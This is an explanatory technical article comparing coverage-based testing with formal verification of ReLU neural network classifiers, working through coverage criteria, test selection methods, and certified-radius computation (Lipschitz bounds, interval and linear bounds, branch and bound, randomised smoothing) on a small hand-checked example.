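# Combining formal verification with coverage-based testing of neural networks to select tests with guarantees

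## What testing and formal verification each establish about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so its developers have to use testing or formal verification to find out how it behaves. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and compares each output with the right answer. It works on networks of almost any size but checks only the inputs that were run. Formal verification proves that the output has a stated property for every input in a mathematically described set, which is usually infinite. It takes far more computation than testing and requires a property that can be written as a formula.

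Several research groups have tried to combine testing with formal verification, so that a modest set of tests also carries a proved guarantee. They choose the tests for their coverage (the share of the network's internal conditions that the tests exercise) or by another criterion. The value of the combination depends on what is guaranteed, and "guarantee" has at least four meanings in this research.

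### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Most of the work concerns classifiers built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The neuron is "on" when the ReLU's input is positive and "off" when it is not. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

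Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. Class A has the score ReLU(x1 + x2) and class B the score ReLU(x1 − x2). Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use the same two neurons as the first layer of a slightly larger teaching example. The difference

m = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

settles the prediction: A when m is positive, B when m is negative (the margin in B's favour is then −m).

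| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | m | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | A |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | B |

Where x1 is positive, the class depends only on the sign of x2, so the line x2 = 0 is the boundary between A and B. Far enough to the left of the origin, both neurons are off and the scores tie at zero.

### What a passed test establishes

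A test needs a right answer, or true label, to compare the network's output with. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an error as an input on which the network and a human judge choose different classes. Under this definition, every test needs a human judgement, which is expensive. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) studies a Hyundai network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene. Using a commercial labelling service's list prices, it estimates that labelling one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 US dollars.

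Test selection is of interest because developers often have a large pool of unlabelled inputs but only enough budget to label a fraction of it. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list three aims for test selection: to expose as many errors as possible, to estimate the network's accuracy on the whole pool, or to find examples worth retraining on. These aims can conflict because the network's accuracy on a set chosen to expose errors understates its accuracy on the whole pool. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a related method, prioritisation, which ranks the whole pool by how likely each input is to expose an error. The tester then labels the highest-ranked inputs first.

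*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. The pool held 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, of which the network misclassified 1,196. The researchers labelled the photographs in order, starting with those for which the network spread its probability most evenly over the ten classes. They stopped when the error rate over the latest twenty labels fell below 5 per cent, which means that the network had classified all twenty correctly. By then they had labelled 2,348 photographs and found 945 errors, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained about 280. The method is very good at finding errors, but 251 remained among the unlabelled photographs, about one in thirty, even though the last twenty labelled photographs contained none.

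The reason is elementary. A test result is a fact about one point. Suppose that A is the right answer for all three inputs in the table. The network passes at (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) and fails at (1, −0.5), and no amount of study of the first two outputs would reveal the failure. One can even alter the network between the tests without disturbing any result. Subtract from m the term

20 × [ReLU(x2 − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(x2 − 0.75) + ReLU(x2 − 0.9)],

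which has the shape of a tent and equals zero unless x2 lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Every number in the m column stays as it was. Yet at (1, 0.75), halfway between two passed tests, m drops from 1.5 to −1.5 and the class flips to B. Any claim about untested inputs therefore rests on something beyond the test results, such as a known limit on how fast the output can change, or the random drawing of tests from the inputs that the system meets in use.

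Networks that nobody has tampered with show the same thing in milder form. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They blended each clear image with an image of the same spot in fog or low sun, using a number between 0 and 1 to set the strength of the disturbance. They then measured the resulting steering bias as a fraction of the largest bias they would tolerate. On an urban road, a network trained only in clear conditions scored 0.69 in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, both inside the limit of 1, but it peaked at 1.01 in 41 per cent fog and 1.87 in 60 per cent low sun. The simulated car left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate peaks, which seems hasty, because the computed bias at full strength was acceptable. Tests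 at the endpoints would still have missed those peaks.

### What a robustness proof establishes

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to decide whether the property holds for every input in the set. In practice, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, it looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

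The most studied property is local robustness, which holds when the predicted class stays the same for every input within a given distance of one input. Distance may mean straight-line distance or, often for images, the largest change to any single pixel. For the small network, local robustness can be proved by hand at the input (1, 0.5) with a straight-line distance of 0.4. Every input that close has x1 of at least 0.6 and x2 of at least 0.1, so x1 + x2 is positive and larger than x1 − x2. The first ReLU therefore exceeds the second, m is positive, and the class is A. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It correctly fails for the altered network with the tent, because (1, 0.75) lies within 0.4 of (1, 0.5).

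Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term maximal safe radius for the greatest distance at which such a claim holds. At (1, 0.5) it is 0.5, the distance to the line x2 = 0. Computing it exactly takes too long for networks of realistic size, so verifiers instead compute a certified radius, a distance within which they have proved local robustness. The inputs within this radius make up the certified ball. The true distance to a change of class may be larger than the certified radius. At (1, 0.5), both 0.4 and 0.1 are valid certified radii. A small certified radius may therefore result from an input close to a boundary or from crude approximations by the verifier.

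*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual three results of a verification query: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, but it can still be useless if it returns "inconclusive" every time. A complete verifier settles every query, given enough time. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the network with simpler bounds that enclose its output, and these bounds may be too loose to settle the query. Complete verifiers split a hard query into easier ones until each is settled, and they tend to run out of time on large networks. A guarantee requires soundness, while incompleteness only leaves more queries without a guarantee. However, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) stress in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the proofs apply to the network in exact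 arithmetic, not to the rounded arithmetic of the deployed program.

None of this makes the output right. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, put the objection plainly: a robustness proof shows that the output is stable around a chosen input, but only that input has a label, and no specification gives the right answer for its neighbours. Consider (1, −0.5). By the argument above with the signs reversed, every input within 0.4 of it belongs to class B. If the right answer there is A, the verifier has proved that the network is reliably wrong across the whole ball. It would issue the certificate all the same, since the calculation uses the network's own prediction and never consults a true label. (Some definitions, including the one that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give for local robustness, do require the class to match the true label of the central input. Someone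 must then supply that label.)

Labelling the centre lets a test check that the network is correct there, but not throughout the certified ball. Suppose that the right answer is A when x2 exceeds 0.3 and B below that. The network passes its test at (1, 0.5), and the certified radius of 0.4 is still valid. But (1, 0.2) lies inside the ball, and there the network predicts A although the right answer is B. To conclude that the network is correct throughout the ball, one must also assume that the right answer does not change inside it. Huang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by using closeness as a proxy for human judgement, treating two images a very small distance apart as the same to a person. The assumption is hard to dispute for changes too faint to see, but it becomes less safe at the larger radii one would like to certify.

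### Four guarantees that a test set might carry

Surveys tend to sort guarantees by logical strength. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), for instance, separates worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals. For a selected test set, sorting guarantees by what they are about is more useful.

A neighbourhood guarantee gives each test input a certified ball around it on which the predicted class does not change. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses proving this for a group of inputs together instead of one at a time. It also notes that people commonly use such balls to "estimate" the network's robustness everywhere, since verifiers for the whole input space do not scale as well. This is only an estimate because the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the balls. For the small network, balls of radius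 0.9 around (1, 1) and 0.4 around (1, 0.5) are both provable, but neither contains (3, 2).

A domain guarantee covers every input in a stated domain, tested or not. The small network predicts A for all inputs with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0.1 and 2, by the same reasoning as before. Yang and Rinard proved a stronger result for a network that estimates a camera's position above an idealised road, bounding its error for every sideways offset and viewing angle in a given range. The right answer for each position is known from the simulated scene, so their result concerns correctness, not just stability. A domain guarantee can also be stricter than any test drive. One of the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues trained kept its lane on the urban road in fog and at night, yet they could not certify it in either condition. Their domain let the strength of the disturbance vary independently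 at each of 133 camera positions, and some combinations pushed the average steering bias past the limit.

A failure-probability guarantee bounds how often the network will be wrong in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the failure probability as the total probability of the inputs on which the network errs, under the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets. A statistical guarantee has the form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, meaning that the failure probability is at most ε with confidence greater than 1 − δ. According to the paper, a deterministic guarantee, which proves the absence of failures, is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Certified balls alone do not provide a bound on the failure probability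 because they contain no information about where real inputs fall. If one input in a thousand in use is (1, −0.5), and A is the right answer there, the small network fails at least once in a thousand times on average, however large the balls around its passed tests.

A selection guarantee is a property of the ranking or selection itself, such as a minimum coverage score for the chosen subset or a proved bound on the number used to order the pool. *CertPri* (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023) ranks inputs by "movement cost", roughly the smallest change to an input that would make the network more confident of the class it already predicts, and derives a lower bound on that cost. The theorem covers only the cost. The link between low cost and misclassification is an observed tendency, so the network may classify an input at the top of the list correctly and one at the bottom wrongly.

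Some of these guarantees imply others. A domain guarantee that the predicted class is constant implies a neighbourhood guarantee for any test whose ball lies inside the domain. If a domain guarantee establishes correctness and the domain contains every input the operational profile can produce, the failure probability is zero. Neighbourhood guarantees imply a domain guarantee only if their balls together cover the domain, which is a very large space for inputs with thousands of pixels. A selection guarantee alone implies none of the other three.

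## Coverage criteria and what a high coverage score shows

Coverage was first used to check the testing of ordinary programs. A tool records which statements or branches the tests execute and reports the share. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a statement they never execute, so a low score is a clear warning. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number, which random testing would almost never hit.

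Statement coverage is of little use for neural networks because the program runs the same arithmetic on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed statements. They give the example of a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network mistakes a clown for a car, only an image that activates both neurons at once will reveal the mistake, and ordinary test sets rarely contain one. However, neuron coverage does not require a single image to activate both neurons. A photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both without revealing the mistake.

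### Four formulas

Let T be the test set, N the set of neurons and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t, often zero, on at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

The small network of the previous section has two neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). On the input (1, 0.5) their outputs are 1.5 and 0.5, so this one test reaches 100 per cent neuron coverage. The input (1, −0.5) also activates both neurons, with outputs 0.5 and 1.5, but the network puts it in the other class. A tester who stopped at full coverage after the first input would not have tested that class.

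*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced finer criteria. For k-multisection coverage, one records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, low(n) and high(n), and cuts the range between them into k equal sections. The score is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ |{i : out(n, x) lies in section i of n for some x in T}| / (k × |N|).

Suppose both neurons ranged from 0 to 2 in training and k is 4. Then (1, 0.5) reaches two of the eight sections, and adding (1, −0.5) raises the score to 50 per cent, so this criterion distinguishes test sets that neuron coverage does not. But the inputs (0.3, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (1.3, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.1) fill all eight sections, and all four are in class A. Raising k does not prevent this, because a tester could use more inputs closer to the class boundary.

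Boundary coverage rewards outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one target above high(n) and one below low(n):

NBC(T) = (|{n : out(n, x) > high(n) for some x in T}| + |{n : out(n, x) < low(n) for some x in T}|) / (2 × |N|).

In the example, the input (3, 0.5) produces the outputs 3.5 and 2.5 and reaches both upper targets. The lower targets are unreachable because a ReLU never returns less than zero, so the score cannot exceed 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues' definition includes only the upper targets.

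Thresholds and sections discard most of the detail in a neuron's output, and they treat each neuron separately. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, to avoid both faults. It is "distribution-aware", meaning that the score depends on how the outputs spread and vary together over the whole test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out the calculation. For each pair of neurons i and j in a layer, one computes the covariance over the test set,

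cov(i, j) = average of (outᵢ − meanᵢ) × (outⱼ − meanⱼ).

For a layer l with m neurons, the score is then

NLC(l) = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. For the test set (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, which gives an NLC of 0.25. One input alone scores zero, and there is no maximum.

### Choosing tests from a pool

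To select tests by coverage, one runs the network on the whole unlabelled pool, which takes little compute, and records what each input would cover. A greedy procedure picks the input that covers the most, then repeatedly adds the input that most increases total coverage until the labelling budget runs out. For the three criteria that count targets, a classical theorem on covering problems guarantees that this procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the coverage of the best possible selection of the same size. This selection guarantee applies only to the coverage score.

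Under coverage, the value of an input depends on what the procedure has already picked. Uncertainty-based methods score each input on its own. DeepGini, one of the best known, uses the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the network assigns to the classes:

Gini(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ².

The Gini score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The tester labels the highest-scoring inputs first. In the small network, using the standard softmax function to convert class scores to probabilities, the input (1, 1) has a Gini score of 0.21, while (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have 0.39. If A is the correct class for all three inputs, the network classifies one of the two tied inputs correctly and the other incorrectly.

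Surprise-based methods compare an input with the training data. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) measures the distance between two inputs by comparing the neuron outputs they produce. It finds the training input of the predicted class that is closest to the new input, then divides the distance between them by the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of another class. A high ratio means the new input is unusual for its predicted class.

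DSA and DeepGini, like the movement cost in CertPri, score each test independently of the others selected, so many of the selected tests can be near-duplicates. According to *SETS* (2026), selecting for uncertainty alone may expose the same underlying fault repeatedly, so the method also selects for diversity.

### How quickly neuron coverage fills up

Neuron coverage can reach its maximum long before testing is thorough. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100 per cent coverage. In their own work on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, a guided search reached full coverage with two inputs, because most inputs activate all of the network's neurons. The search went on to find many more suspected errors after coverage was complete.

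Neuron coverage does not rise this quickly on every network. Ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5 per cent of neurons across LeNet-1 and two larger networks of the same family, and in tests by Pei and colleagues a single input covered less than 10 per cent on most networks. Coverage depends on the network and the activation threshold, so 90 per cent may be trivial to reach on one network and difficult on another. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposes stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC, a rule for testing aviation software, and proves that neuron coverage is weaker than one of them.

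### Whether coverage goes with errors or robustness

Testers hope that a network tested and retrained for high coverage will be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found that improving coverage did not improve robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports correlations for seven criteria, which range from strongly positive to strongly negative when adversarial attacks supply the extra inputs and stay close to zero for natural inputs. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Harel and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage could make inputs less natural and even coincide with finding fewer faults.

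Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, testing 15 selection methods on 30 combinations of a network and a pool of candidate inputs, with 13 networks in all. The data were handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and road images for steering. In many pools, half the inputs came from a shifted source, such as corrupted images or apps from later years. Each method selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs.

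Because many errors can have the same cause, Zhang and colleagues also grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained networks on part of a cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points, depending on the data, compared with 16 to 32 points on other clusters. The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings, some of them calculated from the published results for individual settings. The last column shows how far accuracy on the selected inputs was from accuracy on the whole pool.

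| Selection method | Errors found | Clusters of errors | Accuracy estimate off by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (DSA) | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| k-multisection coverage | 13.5 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 13.8 |

On average, selecting tests for neuron coverage found about half as many errors as selecting them at random, but the results varied widely by task. On Android apps, neuron coverage beat random selection in every setting, and among adversarially altered apps it found 66 errors against 11. On film reviews, it found almost none. In the steering task, where the network outputs an angle and DeepGini and DSA do not apply, neuron coverage found the most errors of any method, an average of 66 against 38 for random selection. So coverage can be a good way to find errors for some tasks, but we can't tell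 which ones from the score alone.

Coverage did better at selecting inputs for retraining. Retraining on inputs chosen for k-multisection coverage raised classification accuracy by 4.37 points on average, the largest gain of any method. However, a method that selects for diverse image or text features gained 4.31 points, and k-multisection coverage was in the statistically best group in only two of the 22 settings.

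### How uncertainty and surprise break down

The large lead of DSA and DeepGini depends on what the pool contains. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested eight error-finding methods on five image collections with two networks each. (The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, appeared in 2025.) They measured "test relative coverage", the number of errors found divided by the number of errors in the pool or by the labelling budget, whichever is smaller. This measure is unrelated to neuron coverage.

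With a budget of 10 per cent of the pool, the simplest method, which selects the inputs whose predicted class has the lowest probability, did best on the original data. It scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.69 for DeepGini, 0.61 for DSA and 0.14 for random selection. Hu and colleagues then added decoys, images that the network classifies correctly but with little confidence. They made these by repeatedly altering the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of ordinary images and keeping the most promising variants. The lowest-probability method's score fell by 86.85 per cent to 0.09, below random selection at 0.13. DeepGini's score fell by 79.25 per cent and DSA's by 73.47 per cent.

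This is a harsh test, because Hu and colleagues added as many decoys as there were tests in the budget, so decoys alone could fill it. A natural pool may contain far fewer. Their second experiment, which is more worrying for safety, added images that the networks misclassified with high confidence (above 95 per cent for four of the five collections). Random selection found about 9 per cent of these errors, but DeepGini and the lowest-probability method found practically none, because any ranking by uncertainty puts a network's most confident mistakes last.

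Hu and colleagues also tested two methods that estimate a network's accuracy from a small sample of inputs, chosen so that their neuron outputs represent those of the whole pool. The results depended on which hidden layer's outputs were used. With the second-to-last layer, one method gave the best estimate in 44 per cent of comparisons and random selection in 38 per cent. With the third-to-last layer, random selection did better than both methods. No layer was best for every network, so a tester cannot know beforehand whether these methods will beat random selection. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that random selection gave more accurate estimates for classification tasks than all four methods designed for this purpose.

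Hu and colleagues excluded coverage criteria from their study because these criteria have a different purpose, so the failures of DeepGini and DSA are not evidence in favour of coverage.

### Coverage as a measure of adequacy

Defenders of coverage can object that counting errors is the wrong way to judge it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* gives the first role of a coverage criterion as quantifying test adequacy, meaning how thoroughly the tests exercise the network's behaviour. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary software, where one test that triggers a bug usually covers less than a full suite that triggers none. A test set of only known failures would find many errors but could leave most normal behaviour untested.

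The objection is fair for raw error counts but less convincing for cluster counts. A method that spreads its tests widely should find more distinct faults than random selection, and in classification neither coverage criterion did so on average. To measure adequacy, a coverage score also needs a usable scale. Kim and colleagues argue that adding tests should never lower the score, that the order of the tests should not affect it, and that it should have a known maximum so that the tester can tell when to stop. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage meet these conditions, but NLC does not.

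In the small network, the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have an NLC of 0.25. Adding (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are closer to the class boundary and arguably more interesting tests, lowers it to 0.13 because the outputs are less spread out on average. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, so the final score depends on the order in which inputs are added. If the two inputs near the boundary come first, the final score is 0.13. If they come last, the procedure discards them and the score stays at 0.25.

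Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC reached 4.22 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 10.42 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every case, although NLC's designers meant the score to reflect all layers.

The review also questions whether coverage measures diversity. Yuan and colleagues had judged criteria partly by whether the scores ranked supposedly diverse test sets above repetitive ones, but how diverse a test set is depends on the measure used. By one published measure, which groups similar inputs and checks how many groups a test set reaches, 40 images represented the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that a full test set must reveal more faults than slightly perturbed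 copies of its images that leave every prediction unchanged. Kim and colleagues tried both on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The original images exposed 44 of the damaged versions, and the perturbed images exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking.

A low coverage score still has some use, since it identifies neurons or output ranges that no test has exercised. But calling a test set adequate requires evidence that links the score to faults. *TEASMA* (2025) proposes assessing adequacy by predicting a test set's ability to detect faults.

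### Why no score extends to untested inputs

The altered network from the previous section, with its tent between x2 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9, can pass every test in a suite that reaches 100 per cent neuron coverage. It has five neurons, the original two and the three that form the tent. The input (1, 1) activates all of them except ReLU(x1 − x2), which (1, 0.5) activates. If A is the right answer, the network passes both tests with full coverage but still predicts B halfway between them, at (1, 0.75).

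The finer criteria have the same limitation. Each score depends only on the neurons' outputs for the tests and, for some criteria, on the ranges recorded in training. Two networks with the same architecture that agree on those numbers get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs. This is also true of DeepGini and DSA, which use the network's outputs on the pool and the training data. So no score on any of these measures, even the maximum, guarantees that an untested input gets the right class, or the same class as a nearby test.

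## How a certified radius is computed, for one input and for a whole test set

Unlike a coverage score, a certified radius extends a test result to untested inputs. Several methods can compute this radius, and they differ in how much computation they need and in how much of the true distance to a change of class they certify.

We can work out the differences by hand on the small network. At the input (1, 1), class A scores 2 and class B scores 0, so the margin is 2. In the maximum norm, distance is the largest change to either coordinate, so the inputs within distance r of (1, 1) form a square with sides of length 2r. The exact radius is 1, because x1 and x2 stay positive in every square with r < 1 and the class changes when x2 falls below zero.

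### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of input distance. If the margin is 2 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit, it stays positive for at least half a unit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general theorem. Suppose that the network's list of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, with the p-norm measuring distance between inputs and between lists of scores. Then

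C(x) = margin(x) / (2^(1/q) × L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

is a valid certified radius. For the maximum norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the divisor is 2L: the winning score may fall at rate L while its rival rises at rate L. In the small network, moving both coordinates by r changes each score by at most 2r. L is therefore 2, and the certified radius is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5.

This is only half the exact radius, because the calculation assumes that both scores move in the worst direction at once. They can't both do so at full rate, since A's score falls fastest only when x1 and x2 both decrease, while B's score rises fastest only when x1 increases. Bounding the difference m directly avoids this problem. Its steepest rate of change is 2, which gives the exact radius, 2/2 = 1. But finding that rate requires checking every combination of on and off neurons. Two neurons have four combinations, and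 each further neuron can double the number.

The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. Brau and colleagues describe this as overly pessimistic. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network never changes nearly that fast. Estimating the constant from sampled slopes with extreme-value statistics gives larger radii, but they aren't proved. Even the smallest valid constant reflects the steepest place in the input space. In the network altered with the tent, m can change by 22 per unit, so the certified radius at (1, 1) drops to 2/22, or about 0.09, although the class doesn't change until a distance of 0.18.

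Developers can avoid the problem by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and training the network to produce large margins. A single run of the network then yields both the class and a certified radius, so certifying a pool of 10,000 inputs takes about as much computation as classifying it. This is the least computationally demanding method, but it's of little use to a tester who receives an ordinary network that someone else has already trained.

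### Passing bounds through the layers

For an ordinary network, a verifier can work through the layers and compute limits on each neuron's output that hold for every input in the ball. The simplest limits are intervals. Take r = 0.4. Both coordinates lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so x1 + x2 lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.8 and 0.8. After the ReLUs, A's score is at least 1.2 and B's is at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.4, which proves robustness. For a general r, the bound is

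m ≥ (2 − 2r) − 2r = 2 − 4r,

which is positive for every r below 0.5. Interval bounds thus certify 0.5, the same radius as the Lipschitz constant of the scores, and for the same reason: they ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same x1 and x2.

Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. The difficulty lies with unstable neurons, those that are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Here the second neuron is unstable, since its input z = x1 − x2 ranges from −2r to 2r. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + r, which joins the two ends of its graph. Putting this line in place of B's score gives

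m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − r = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − r ≥ 2 − 3r,

so linear bounds certify a radius of 2/3. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a description of the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which uses bounds of this kind. It adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound as far as possible.

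### Splitting on neurons

Complete verifiers use branch and bound to recover the rest of the exact radius. They pick an unstable neuron and treat the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In each case, the neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no approximation.

At r = 0.9, the linear bound is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, which is inconclusive. The first neuron is on throughout the square, since x1 + x2 is at least 0.2, so only the second needs to be split into cases. When it is off, B's score is zero and m = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.2. When it is on, m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which is also at least 0.2. These cases cover the whole square, so the network is robust at 0.9. For any r below 1, the same argument gives a bound of 2 − 2r, which is positive, so splitting recovers the exact radius.

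In a larger network, one split is rarely enough, so the verifier splits each unsettled case on another neuron, producing a tree of subproblems. With K unstable neurons the tree could have 2^K branches, but the verifier stops splitting a branch as soon as its bound turns positive. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, list tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 for five image classifiers. They also found that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next. Their verifier therefore splits several neurons at once, then searches for the depth at which the bound turns positive instead of checking every level. On 500 queries, this cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent.

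Improvements of this size do not change the worst case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result of Katz and colleagues that Brau and colleagues recount. One of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP shows the connection by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into verification queries. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

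ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

returns 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more neurons per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the query is then a solution to the formula, and a proof of the query shows that the formula has none. A verifier that settled every such query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Until recently, researchers could make a stronger claim by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Any lower bound on verification time that assumed the hypothesis is no longer supported by it. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis and still holds.

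### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it works on networks too large for branch and bound. However, it certifies a different classifier. To classify an input, one makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority class. This procedure is the smoothed classifier. Let pA be the probability that the network puts a noisy copy in the top class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction then stays the same within a straight-line distance of

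R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

For a large network, pA cannot be computed exactly. The calculation instead uses a lower bound on pA, estimated from the sample, that holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. At (1, 1), with σ = 0.5, the small network puts about 97.7 per cent of noisy copies in class A, which would give a radius of about 1. If the lower bound from the sample is only 0.95, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82.

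The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies sampled. If all of 1,000 copies fall in the same class, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 do, it is 3.81σ, which is about 50 per cent larger for a hundred times the computation. The confidence applies to each input separately, so if 1,000 test inputs are certified at 99.9 per cent, about one certificate may be false. To have 99.9 per cent confidence in all 1,000 together, a tester can require 99.9999 per cent for each.

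The smoothed classifier can disagree with the network it is built from. For example, the network with the tent predicts B at (1, 0.75), but with σ = 0.5 it puts about 80 per cent of the noisy copies of that input in class A. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts A there, with a radius of about 0.4. A tester who relies on the certificate must test and deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for every prediction.

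### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

Bound propagation gave a formula in r for the small network, but on a real network a verifier usually checks one radius at a time. Binary search uses these checks to find a certified radius. This works because robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one.

Suppose a tester knows that the radius at (1, 1) lies between 0 and 1.5. A complete verifier proves robustness at the midpoint, 0.75. It then finds a counterexample at 1.125, proves robustness at 0.9375 and finds another counterexample at 1.031. After these four queries, the exact radius must lie between 0.9375 and 1.031, and the certified radius is the lower of the two. Each further query halves the gap. With interval bounds, the same search is inconclusive at 0.75, proves robustness at 0.375, is inconclusive at 0.5625 and proves robustness at 0.469. The certified radius of 0.469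 is valid, but 0.5625 is not an upper limit on the exact radius, because the verifier found no counterexample there.

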